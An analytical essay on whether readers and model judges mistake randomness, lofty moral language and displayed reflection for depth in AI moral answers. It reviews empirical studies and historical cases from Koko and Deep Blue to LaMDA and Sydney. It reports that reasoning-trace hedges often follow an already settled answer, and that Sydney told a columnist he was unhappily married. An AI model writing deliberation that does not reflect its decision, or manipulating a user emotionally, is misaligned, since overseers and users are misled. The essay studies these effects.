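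The yes-or-no format limits what we can learn about language models from the experiment. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on digital media, argues that severely restricting what a system can say protects the illusion that it has a mind. A random "yes" cannot be ungrammatical or get the father's name wrong, but free text can contain these and many other mistakes that could break the illusion. Eisenmann and colleagues note that conversations with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could break down when repeated attempts at understanding failed.

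A language model produces coherent arguments even for verdicts it reached by chance, so being able to spot gibberish would not help readers notice that a verdict was random.

### Sentences that only sound profound

In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published readers' ratings of what they called "pseudo-profound bullshit", grammatical sentences put together at random from impressive words, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) reports that 198 people rated such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The 30 sentences averaged 2.56.

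People rated motivational sayings as the most profound and mundane statements as the least, with the meaningless sentences in between. On average, readers could therefore tell that something was missing from the nonsense, but they still found it more profound than plain sentences that meant something.

Only a rating of 1 gives a sentence no credit for profundity, because 2 means "somewhat profound" and 3 means "fairly profound". Meaningless sentences averaged 2.56, between those two labels, so people gave them a fair amount of credit. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below the midpoint of 3 as a judgment that a sentence is not profound, which doesn't seem to fit the labels.

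People who scored higher on verbal intelligence, or who tended to deliberate more, were better at recognizing that the sentences were empty. This gives some reason to prefer careful, articulate raters. It does not show that experts in ethics would do better than other careful readers. Because the finding is a correlation, it also does not show whether asking someone to think harder would make them less easily impressed.

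A sentence nobody meant can still prompt a worthwhile thought. A reader of the sentence about consciousness might start wondering whether her sense of self depends on her memories fitting together. That may be a good thought, but it came from her, and a rater needs to know what the model contributed. Some raters may also be generous to every sentence, in which case their high scores for nonsense reflect leniency more than gullibility. The mundane and motivational sentences help separate the two, and some questionnaires on moral judgment include lofty but meaningless items for a similar purpose.

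Readers can also check a moral answer against the facts of its case, which they cannot do with an isolated sentence. For example, they can see whether an answer about the dying father mentions that he asked for the truth. Readers are therefore probably better at recognizing a moral answer that ignores its case than an empty aphorism.

### Model judges and profundity

Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave the same sentences to GPT-4 and five smaller models, with 20 repetitions. GPT-4 rated the meaningless ones at 3.70 on average, more than a point higher than people did, and most of the other models also rated them above the midpoint. Tk-Instruct was the exception, and it also underrated motivational sayings.

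GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational sentences about as much as meaningless ones, and its ratings correlated with people's across sentences. It seems more generous in general than biased towards nonsense. Four of the other models overrated only the meaningless sentences, or overrated them more than the rest. A model that adds a point to every rating can still pick the better of two answers, but a bias towards impressive nonsense will sometimes lead it to pick the worse one.

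Including one to three examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4's ratings of the meaningless sentences to the human level without changing its other ratings. Telling it to think step by step did not help, but the researchers let each model produce only a single token, its rating, so it could not write out any steps. The version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback gave higher ratings than the version without that training. The researchers suggest that such training may make models too credulous, although this is one comparison within one model family.

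These models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for the judges of 2026, many of which reason before they answer. In a somewhat newer test, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to spot faults such as empty rhetoric and weasel words in text written by models. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, o3-mini matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. When at least 80% of the raters agreed, it matched them every time.

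The human raters in those studies hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority view of raters who disagree this much is an unreliable standard, so an occasional mismatch with it may be the majority's error. The perfect score on clear cases is more informative and suggests that o3-mini could recognise obviously empty text. However, the test did not repeat the profundity ratings or focus on moral arguments, whose emptiness may be harder to detect.

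### Answers in the language of the highest moral stages

Moral answers have their own impressive vocabulary. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages, which differ in the reasons people give. In his best-known case, Heinz cannot afford the drug he needs to save his dying wife and considers stealing it. At Stages 1 and 2, people appeal to punishment and self-interest, such as the risk that Heinz would go to prison. At Stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, for example that society depends on respect for the law. At Stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

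Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They either posed the dilemma directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. They then had other models assign more than 600 answers to stages of moral reasoning.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
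|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

(A breakdown by model in the same paper implies that only about 2% of answers were at Stage 4, which would make the contrast with people even sharper.)

Larger models scored somewhat higher overall, but size made little difference. The models' averages ranged from Stage 5.00 to 6.00, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, slightly above a model with four times as many parameters. The way the researchers prompted the models had no significant effect.

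Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning from training that rewards it, without learning to reason that way. Even if they are wrong about the cause, when nearly every model talks about dignity and universal rights, the last fraction in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so such talk cannot help an evaluator pick out the models that reason well.

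Their evidence that the models do not reason is weaker. They report that each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another, and compare this to a system that gives identical outputs to different inputs. But the models' decisions did change. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and broken-promise dilemmas, nearly always kept it when a doctor had to decide whether to tell the truth, and were divided over the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. Someone who always argues from principle but reaches different conclusions because the cases differ would produce the same pattern.

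The researchers also found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that fitted Stage 3 or 4 better, which they call "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Across all the models, justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated.

This kind of mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and reasons from any stage can support the same choice. A person may refuse to steal because she fears prison or because she believes that everyone's rights deserve equal respect. Part of the analysis depends on the assumption that principled reasoners will break rules, so it would count someone who refuses for the second reason as inconsistent. Some of the answers that Elkins and Chun coded argued for the opposite of the stated decision,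 and these are much clearer examples of reasons that do not fit a verdict.

No human checked the stages assigned by the three model judges. Their average scores were similar, between 5.35 and 5.47, but the judges may all favor elevated language. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what training rewards, so the scoring and the training may favor the same style. If the judges mistake lofty wording for advanced reasoning, the 86% at Stages 5 and 6 measures how models write. That would still be useful to anyone inclined to treat the writing as a sign of depth.

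### What readers notice and what they miss

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether reasons affect how people respond to moral advice. When they asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes advised for it and sometimes against it, depending on the wording. They chose one answer of each kind and made a copy of each without the argument. Each of 1,269 people read one version, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor, and judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley.

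| Source of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to sacrifice one | Thought so after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice strongly influenced people's judgments, and removing the argument made no significant difference to that influence. Readers did find the advice less plausible without an argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one, and the moral advisor's ratings fell by a similar amount. Krügel and colleagues infer that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out and look for a justification afterwards. People who followed the advice found the same words more plausible when they came from ChatGPT than from the moral advisor. The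 researchers think this added plausibility made up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority.

People can follow advice without finding it deep, and the experiment used only one dilemma. The plausibility ratings, which are closer to judgments of depth, did depend on whether the advice came with an argument. But ChatGPT had argued for both sides and each participant saw only one, so none of them could notice that it had recommended the opposite just as confidently.

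The evidence suggests that readers are fairly good at noticing what is visible in a text. They can tell whether an answer gives reasons, they rank empty sentences below meaningful inspirational ones, and they sometimes agree on blatant cases of empty rhetoric. They are much worse at recognizing that an answer was random, at least when it is short or comes with a sensible argument.

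## Whether doubt and changes of mind raise or lower a speaker's standing

The most serious objection to the view that evaluators mistake unpredictability for thought is that people often think less of someone who changes a moral position. Readers who cannot tell that a verdict was random may still notice when it changes. If voters punish a senator for reversing herself on the death penalty, it would be odd for them to admire a chatbot that does the same.

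### Leaders who switch sides

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) ran 15 online experiments, involving 5,552 participants, on political and business leaders who changed their minds. According to a University of Utah press release, the researchers thought audiences might see a courageous evolution in a leader's thinking. Audiences mostly saw hypocrisy, as *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* in Neuroscience News reports.

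Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of the experiments, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician gave either a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") or a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides. After the switch, they rated politicians who had first given a moral reason as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had first given a practical one, and no more courageous. Even participants who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less.

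The researchers tried to eliminate the effect, but it persisted when the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, when the leader did not depend on popular support, and among participants who thought there was no objective morality. The effect was modest, and some of the 15 experiments found nothing significant on their own, but the combined data supported it.

Every politician in the main comparison had changed position. The experiments therefore show that abandoning a moral stance damages a politician's standing more than abandoning a practical one, but they provide less evidence about how someone who wavers compares with someone who never does. The result still suggests that a chatbot would lose standing by reversing a moral verdict.

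Kreps and colleagues think people treat a moral stance as a commitment that a leader should not break. It is unclear whether people hold chatbots to commitments in the same way. A user who thinks of the model as one continuing adviser may feel that it has broken a commitment when its stance changes, but an evaluator who knows that each conversation starts without memory of earlier ones may not.

The ratings also covered hypocrisy, effectiveness, courage and support, but not how carefully the leader had thought. A voter can believe that a senator changed her position after careful thought and still resent her for it. So the experiments are evidence against the idea that reversals make a speaker look good, but an evaluator could stop trusting a model and still believe it had thought carefully.

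### Quick and slow decisions

Doubt before a decision can also lower a person's standing. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin "was able to decide quickly", while Nate decided only after "long and careful deliberation". In one version both men handed the wallet in, and in the other both kept the money.

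Participants thought that Justin, who decided quickly, had better moral character than Nate, who deliberated, when both returned the wallet, and worse character when both kept it. They took Justin's speed as a sign of certainty, rating his certainty at 6.17 out of 7 and Nate's at 2.33, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in character ratings. An honest person should not need long to decide against stealing, so Nate's deliberation made his honesty less impressive.

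A second experiment, with 553 students, used a more disturbing case. Pamela's rich employer, whose interest in her young son makes her suspicious, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. Students condemned her more for accepting quickly than slowly, and thought quick acceptance showed a stronger desire for money relative to her wish to protect her children. They admired a quick refusal slightly more than a slow one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

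In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), by contrast, people judged a hospital director more harshly the longer he took to decide between saving a sick child and buying equipment, whichever he chose. Critcher and colleagues repeated the version in which he lets the child die and found the reverse. Their 181 students were more punitive toward the director who decided quickly, averaging 4.15 on a nine-point scale, against 3.39 for the slow one. In a further version, deciding quickly to let the child die lowered a director's character rating by 0.94 points, while deciding quickly to save him raised it by only 0.23.

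Hesitation, then, costs a speaker something with people who approve of the decision and protects him with people who don't. If half of a model's readers thought its verdict wrong, and the last two figures carried over, a hesitant answer would gain about a third of a point on average:

$$0.5 \times 0.94 - 0.5 \times 0.23 \approx 0.36$$

But these figures may not apply to AI models. Critcher and colleagues say their account applies only where people can tell the moral course from the immoral one, and makes no prediction about true dilemmas. Models' verdicts vary most in those dilemmas. The researchers also asked about the person's moral principles rather than the quality of his reasoning, and someone could think Nate more thoughtful than Justin and still trust Justin more with her lost wallet.

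### Chatbots that reflect aloud

Evidence about chatbots is more favourable to displays of reflection. Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reviews what leads people to think that a chatbot is conscious, and draws on an experiment reported in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025). Three researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, for eight features. Then 123 South Koreans rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage.

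Kang and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's ratings, and the model was significant for 82 participants. Of these, 39 rated passages as more conscious when they contained more "metacognitive self-reflection", and 35 did so when the AI expressed emotions of its own. Displays of knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. One cluster of participants responded strongly to unexpectedness, meaning novel connections between ideas. This gives some support to the view that unpredictability suggests a mind, though the cluster was only one of seven.

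The study has weaknesses as evidence about moral reasoning. "Self-reflection" meant that the AI recognised itself as a distinct entity and examined its internal states, which is much closer to claiming consciousness than to having second thoughts about a verdict. The passages compared also differed in many other ways, so something other than self-reflection may have raised the ratings.

Comșa cites a 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues in which people who attributed more consciousness to an AI were, if anything, less willing to follow its advice, so seeming conscious is not the same as seeming wise. Researchers should be concerned, though, that participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, rated AI consciousness as more likely overall. Phillips and de Visser had expected familiarity to limit such attributions.

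In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 Americans told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Some participants saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. The text focused on either emotional support ("I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment") or expertise. The rest saw no thinking. The instructions that produced the advice were the same for everyone.

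| Average rating | No thinking | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1* | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6* |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6* | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.7* | 4.2 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

An asterisk marks a rating significantly higher than the rating without thinking. A sentence or two of stated good intentions was enough to make the chatbot seem more caring or trustworthy. One participant said it seemed to be "deliberating my circumstances". Competence ratings did not rise significantly, which is similar to Ebert and Wegner's results with triangles.

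Part of the effect may come from the delay. Only the groups that saw thinking had to wait five seconds for the panel, and several participants took the pause as a sign of effort. People read Nate's slowness the opposite way, perhaps because a personal problem seems to deserve more time than a lost wallet.

Visible thinking can also backfire. Some participants expected more personal or sophisticated advice after reading it and were disappointed, including one who wrote that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Others found the emotional version fake or patronising. None of the thinking contained doubt or a change of mind, so Cox and colleagues show that displaying reflection can raise a speaker's standing, but they don't show whether changing one's mind has the same effect.

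### What "wait" reports

The reasoning that current models write before answering often contains apparent second thoughts, such as "wait" or "let me double-check". These are less reliable signs of a conflict that the model is working through than they seem, because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers, which gives a model no direct incentive to describe its own state accurately. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that the models are not "cooperative speakers".

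Researchers can test whether such words matter by cutting the reasoning short. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three open models after each sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. One model, Gemma 4, often reached that point after 13% to 23% of the text. After the jump, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

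Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the reasoning of another model, gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the reasoning, it kept its answer only 61% of the time. They conclude that the later text has little or no effect. This slightly overstates the result, because changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of answers. Still, much of what looked like deliberation came after the model had settled on an answer.

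Before the jump, by contrast, models often held one answer with high confidence and then replaced it, so some of the revision was real. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "wait" before the jump, when the model may be rethinking, from one after it, when the model is usually checking or restating a result. A reader who sees only the words cannot easily tell the two apart.

Boppana and colleagues studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with another language model that read the reasoning as it unfolded. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the other model could. On hard science questions, the predictions of the two improved at closer to the same pace, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

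Evidence from Boppana and colleagues also gives some support to readers who take "wait" seriously. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the model's leaning, but the results were inconsistent on whether the words and the shift came at the same time. These results are compatible with what Scalena and colleagues found, because a response can contain one real change of answer and then several rechecks that change nothing. A "wait" is therefore better evidence that the model was unsure at some point than that it was changing its answer just then.

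Counting phrases of reversal, such as "wait", does not measure how well a model reasons. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" made up 87% of the matches for such phrases, and the researchers do not treat their count as a count of real revisions. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on competition maths, wrong solutions spent more of their later stages in heavy revision than correct ones did. Hard problems probably cause both the errors and the revision, but a reader who preferred the most heavily revised reasoning would still often prefer a wrong solution.

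Models can also revise their answers without any visible sign. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason in internal numbers rather than words. In 32% of cases they settled on one answer and then switched to another, and they were more accurate in those cases than in the rest. An evaluator who relied on the word "wait" to spot revisions would give the models no credit for these.

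None of these studies used moral dilemmas, but researchers could apply the same method to them. Suppose they interrupt a model's reasoning about whether the daughter may lie to her dying father, have it answer many times from that point, and get "permissible" in 70% of attempts. The model's next sentence is "Wait, he has a right to know", and when they repeat the test after it, the share drops to 20%. That drop would mean the verdict changed at that sentence, and probably because of it. If the share instead stays at 70% to the end, the sentence may have impressed a reader without affecting the verdict.

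### Contradictions that no user can see

Users often can't punish a reversal because each of them gets only one answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied this situation in December 2022 in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. They showed each participant a single answer from the contradictory trolley advice that they reused in their later experiment on arguments.

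In the bridge version of the trolley problem, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. Among those told the advice came from a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgments about diverting the trolley with a switch.

Participants did not notice how much the advice had affected them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments they said they would have made differed according to the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers if they had set it aside.

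The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people, those who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. They may have paid more attention to the advice than the others did, so its effect on a typical user could be smaller. But *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found an effect. In its two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though not decisions based on negative emotions.

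By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side, so the example is out of date. It is still the simplest case of instability that didn't lower a speaker's standing.

### A possible reconciliation

Most of these findings would fit the conjecture that speakers lose credit when they reverse themselves without explanation, but may gain it when they present the reversal as reflection. On this account, an evaluator who compares separate runs sees two conflicting verdicts with no explanation of the change, and marks the model down. An evaluator who reads one long answer that changes from "permissible" to "wrong" after a "wait" takes the change as a sign of thought, and marks the model up. Unpredictability would then earn credit only when the text included a reason for it, and not simply because people want to predict what is around them.

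Kreps and colleagues found a little support for this. Leaders who attributed their change of mind to a personally transformative experience, such as time spent with a prisoner on death row, seemed more courageous but no less hypocritical. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that such studies omit details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. With those details, an honest explanation might help more.

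Other evidence from the same experiments counts against the conjecture. In one scenario, the politician explained turning against the death penalty by saying that nobody can be completely certain a convicted person is guilty. This is a good reason, but participants still thought the politician was hypocritical. An explanation may help a chatbot more, since nobody suspects it of wanting votes, but that is a guess.

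A direct test would show people two successive answers about the dying father, in one of four versions:

- Both answers call the lie permissible.
- The second answer calls it wrong without mentioning the first.
- The second answer calls it wrong and explains that the first gave too little weight to the father's wish to know.
- The second answer reconsiders at similar length but still calls the lie permissible.

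Participants would rate depth and trustworthiness separately, because a reversal could raise one and lower the other.

The conjecture would be false if evaluators found the unexplained reversal as deep as the steady verdict, or the explained reversal no deeper than the unexplained one. If they found reconsideration without a reversal as deep as the explained reversal, they would be responding only to language that sounds reflective, not to the change of verdict. Even if they found the explained reversal deepest, they might be right, because a model can change its verdict for the reason it gives. To show that they were mistaken, researchers would have to attach equally good explanations to reversals that happened by chance.

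## Past cases of errors read as depth, and the social pressures behind them

Long before chatbots gave moral advice, people had to decide whether an animal's or a machine's odd response was a mistake or something cleverer. The best-known cases are anecdotes remembered for their striking interpretations, so they do not show how often people mistake errors for cleverness. They are more useful for seeing how people keep believing an interpretation despite contrary evidence, and what finally corrects them.

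### A gorilla's jokes

In July 1972 the psychologist Francine Patterson began teaching sign language to Koko, a one-year-old gorilla. Six years later she estimated that Koko regularly used about 375 signs. Koko also made many mistakes. In *Conversations With a Gorilla*, Patterson (1978) put the word "errors" in quotation marks and thought that these mistakes revealed Koko's personality.

| What Koko did | How Patterson explained it |
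|---|---|
| Called a white towel red, then held up a speck of red lint, grinning | A joke |
| Made a perfect sign for "drink", but at her ear, grinning | A joke |
| Responded wrongly without a grin | Disobedience |
| Chose a flower as something good to eat in an IQ test | A gorilla's tastes |
| Chose a tree over a house as shelter from rain | A natural choice for a gorilla |

Each explanation is plausible on its own, but if all of them are allowed, almost nothing Koko did could count as a mistake. Patterson even suggested that "such brattiness may indicate intelligence rather than its absence".

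Some of Koko's contrariness was regular enough to predict. When she was breaking plastic spoons, one of Patterson's colleagues signed "Good break them", and Koko stopped bending the spoons and started kissing them. An animal that reliably does the opposite of what people ask must understand them, just as a student who gets every true-or-false question wrong must know the answers. But to show that Koko did this reliably, Patterson would have had to count all the requests, including those where Koko did something unrelated. She described only a few examples, and conceded that behaviour such as lying is hard to prove.

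Her critics included Thomas Sebeok, who studied signs and communication, and his wife, Jean Umiker-Sebeok. In a letter of December 1980, they asked where else Koko had put her hand while her trainer was trying to get her to sign "drink". The trainer had kept trying for some time, so Koko had probably moved her hands in many directions and made many faces. If the trainer remembered only the sign at the ear and the grin, the joke may have been an accident. They also complained that Patterson had published only one series of tests in which the experimenter did not know the right answer.

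Patterson's last reply, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1981, mostly concerned Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had quoted strings of Koko's signs as evidence that she did not use language. Patterson objected that he had left out the context, and that similar excerpts could make a young child's speech look senseless. She added that 40% of Koko's utterances in the samples in her thesis were spontaneous. She also argued that a documentary about Koko could not settle the matter, because the camera crew had filmed in fragments and the producer had edited them further. She wrote that only continuous recordings by her own staff would allow a valid analysis.

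That was a good objection to the critics' evidence, but it applied equally to Patterson's own stories about jokes. She called the Sebeoks' letter "shrill and offensive" and said she would rather spend her time talking to the gorillas, so she did not answer their question about the other gestures in that exchange.

### Nonsense that counted as whimsy

In the first contest for the Loebner Prize, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, ten judges typed messages to eight hidden partners, six of which were programs. The judges ranked the partners from least to most human and marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes and had to stay on one topic. The organisers had deliberately chosen judges with no special knowledge of computers. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the contest, at which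 Shieber was a referee.

Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation". It often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns changed, sometimes wrongly. When one judge remarked that a poet's whimsy differs from most people's, the program repeated nearly the whole message and asked how the judge knew that. Five of the ten judges still thought it was human. The other five programs used similar tricks to discuss subjects such as burgundy wine and dry martinis, but fooled the judges only three times out of 50.

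Shieber thinks the choice of topic explains the difference. A non sequitur is a mistake in a conversation about wine, but it is expected in a whimsical one. When the program produced an apt reply by chance, judges could take it for wit.

The rules also protected the program by banning "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if it came back later, and then asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rules. Evaluators measure a model's noise floor by repeating a question, so the contest had banned one of the simplest checks for random answers.

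A technical fault may have added to the errors by leaving only two human participants. The judges had been told to expect at least two, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases. He also noted that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one real person.

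The judges were deciding whether their partner was human, not whether it was thoughtful. But a hard moral dilemma can hide a model's errors much as whimsy hid the program's. If a rater expects a good reasoner to feel pulled both ways, a random reversal looks like an appropriate response.

### Deep Blue's bug and AlphaGo's move 37

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a six-game match against Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning, Deep Blue made a terrible move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, said in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the machine had been calculating a move to prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a random one at the last second. Another engineer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in his book about the project that a colleague fixed the bug that night. The bug had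 already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match.

Kasparov didn't know about the bug. The statistician Nate Silver has said that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good" (quoted in Friedel, 2014, *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*). In Silver's account, as Boyd retells it in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov spent the evening studying the move with the help of his own chess computer and decided that Deep Blue was trying to lure him into a long, losing sequence. Deep Blue was losing whatever it played, so anyone who studied the obvious alternative for long enough could find a reason to reject it.

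Through his aide, Mig Greengard, Kasparov told Foo that it was ridiculous to suppose the move had affected his later play. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt also calls the supposed effect "idle speculation". The bug is well documented, but how Kasparov interpreted it is much less certain.

Kasparov's reaction to the second game is clearer, because he described it himself. He had set a trap by offering Deep Blue material that computers usually grabbed. It played a quiet bishop move instead, and he later wrote that it had shown "a very human sense of danger". According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), programmers had a plainer explanation. The machine had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, and had found that grabbing the material at once would give Kasparov good play,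 while the bishop move kept its gains without that drawback.

Later in the same game Deep Blue blundered, giving Kasparov a chance to force a draw. He missed it and resigned. Greengard explained that Kasparov had assumed a computer would never allow that, asking, "How could something play like God, then play like an idiot"? The draw lay a few moves deeper than the program could search.

After the third game, Kasparov couldn't reconcile the brilliant bishop move with the missed draw, so he suggested that human players might have been choosing some of Deep Blue's moves. He inferred a human mind from uneven performance, though this led him to suspect cheating rather than admire the machine.

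Nineteen years later, experts made the opposite mistake. In March 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for an error. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program "merely a machine" until this move convinced him that it was creative.

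AlphaGo's strange moves were not always deep. In the fourth game, it made a mistake at move 79 and lost. According to WFDD's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores Win Against Computer*, the program estimated its chance of winning at around 70% when it made the mistake, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo made another apparent mistake in the fifth game, which it won. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, thought the apparent mistake might have been a creative new idea.

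A game's result is good evidence about a player but weaker evidence about a single move, since a strong player can win despite a mistake, as Deep Blue did in the second game. Analysts can usually settle whether a move was good by playing on from the disputed position and seeing who wins. Nobody can test a verdict on the dying father's case this way, so an evaluator who sees depth in a strange verdict can go on seeing it indefinitely.

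### LaMDA and Sydney

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudice and asking it about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022). He decided that LaMDA was sentient and published a conversation as evidence.

Most readers of that conversation saw nothing erratic in it. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) says that he and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's responses. The original document, which TweakTown quotes, adds that it was "intended to be enjoyable to read". Such editing can greatly change a conversation even if every response is genuine, because the editors choose which responses to keep and which prompts those responses appear to answer.

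LaMDA was less consistent than the transcript suggests. When Nitasha Tiku, who reported the story for the *Washington Post*, asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot he thought she wanted. He may have been right that LaMDA adapted its answers to the questioner. But that would also explain why it claimed to have a soul when talking to Lemoine, who was curious about souls. He kept his view even after Google reviewed his concerns, rejected them and dismissed him that July.

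Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was far more visibly erratic. In February 2023 it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Roose did not think it was sentient, but he found the conversation deeply unsettling. Other users decided Microsoft was suppressing a real personality and called on the company to free it.

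The *Times* published the whole two-hour conversation, so readers could see that Roose had first asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited users to five turns at a time. The outbursts became much rarer, which supports the idea that long conversations contributed to them. The drop did not persuade people who thought Microsoft had silenced Sydney, since they would have expected the same result.

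### Claude's spiritual conversations

In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with few instructions, the conversations usually turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in emojis or near silence. Even when researchers had given the model a particular task, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this.

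The drift towards spiritual themes was odd but regular. Some readers took it as showing what the model cares about when left alone. It could also have grown from a slight leaning towards such themes in every reply, as each copy built on what the other had just written. The regularity fits both explanations. Researchers could learn more by pairing Claude with a partner that never responds to spiritual language. If Claude still kept returning to the subject, feedback between the copies could not be the whole explanation.

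By then, some users had formed communities around similar writing. Adele Lopez described them in September 2025 on the forum LessWrong. Members shared mystical texts their chatbots had written, many about spirals and recursion, and treated them as messages from an awakened being. They also posted prompts that could bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots.

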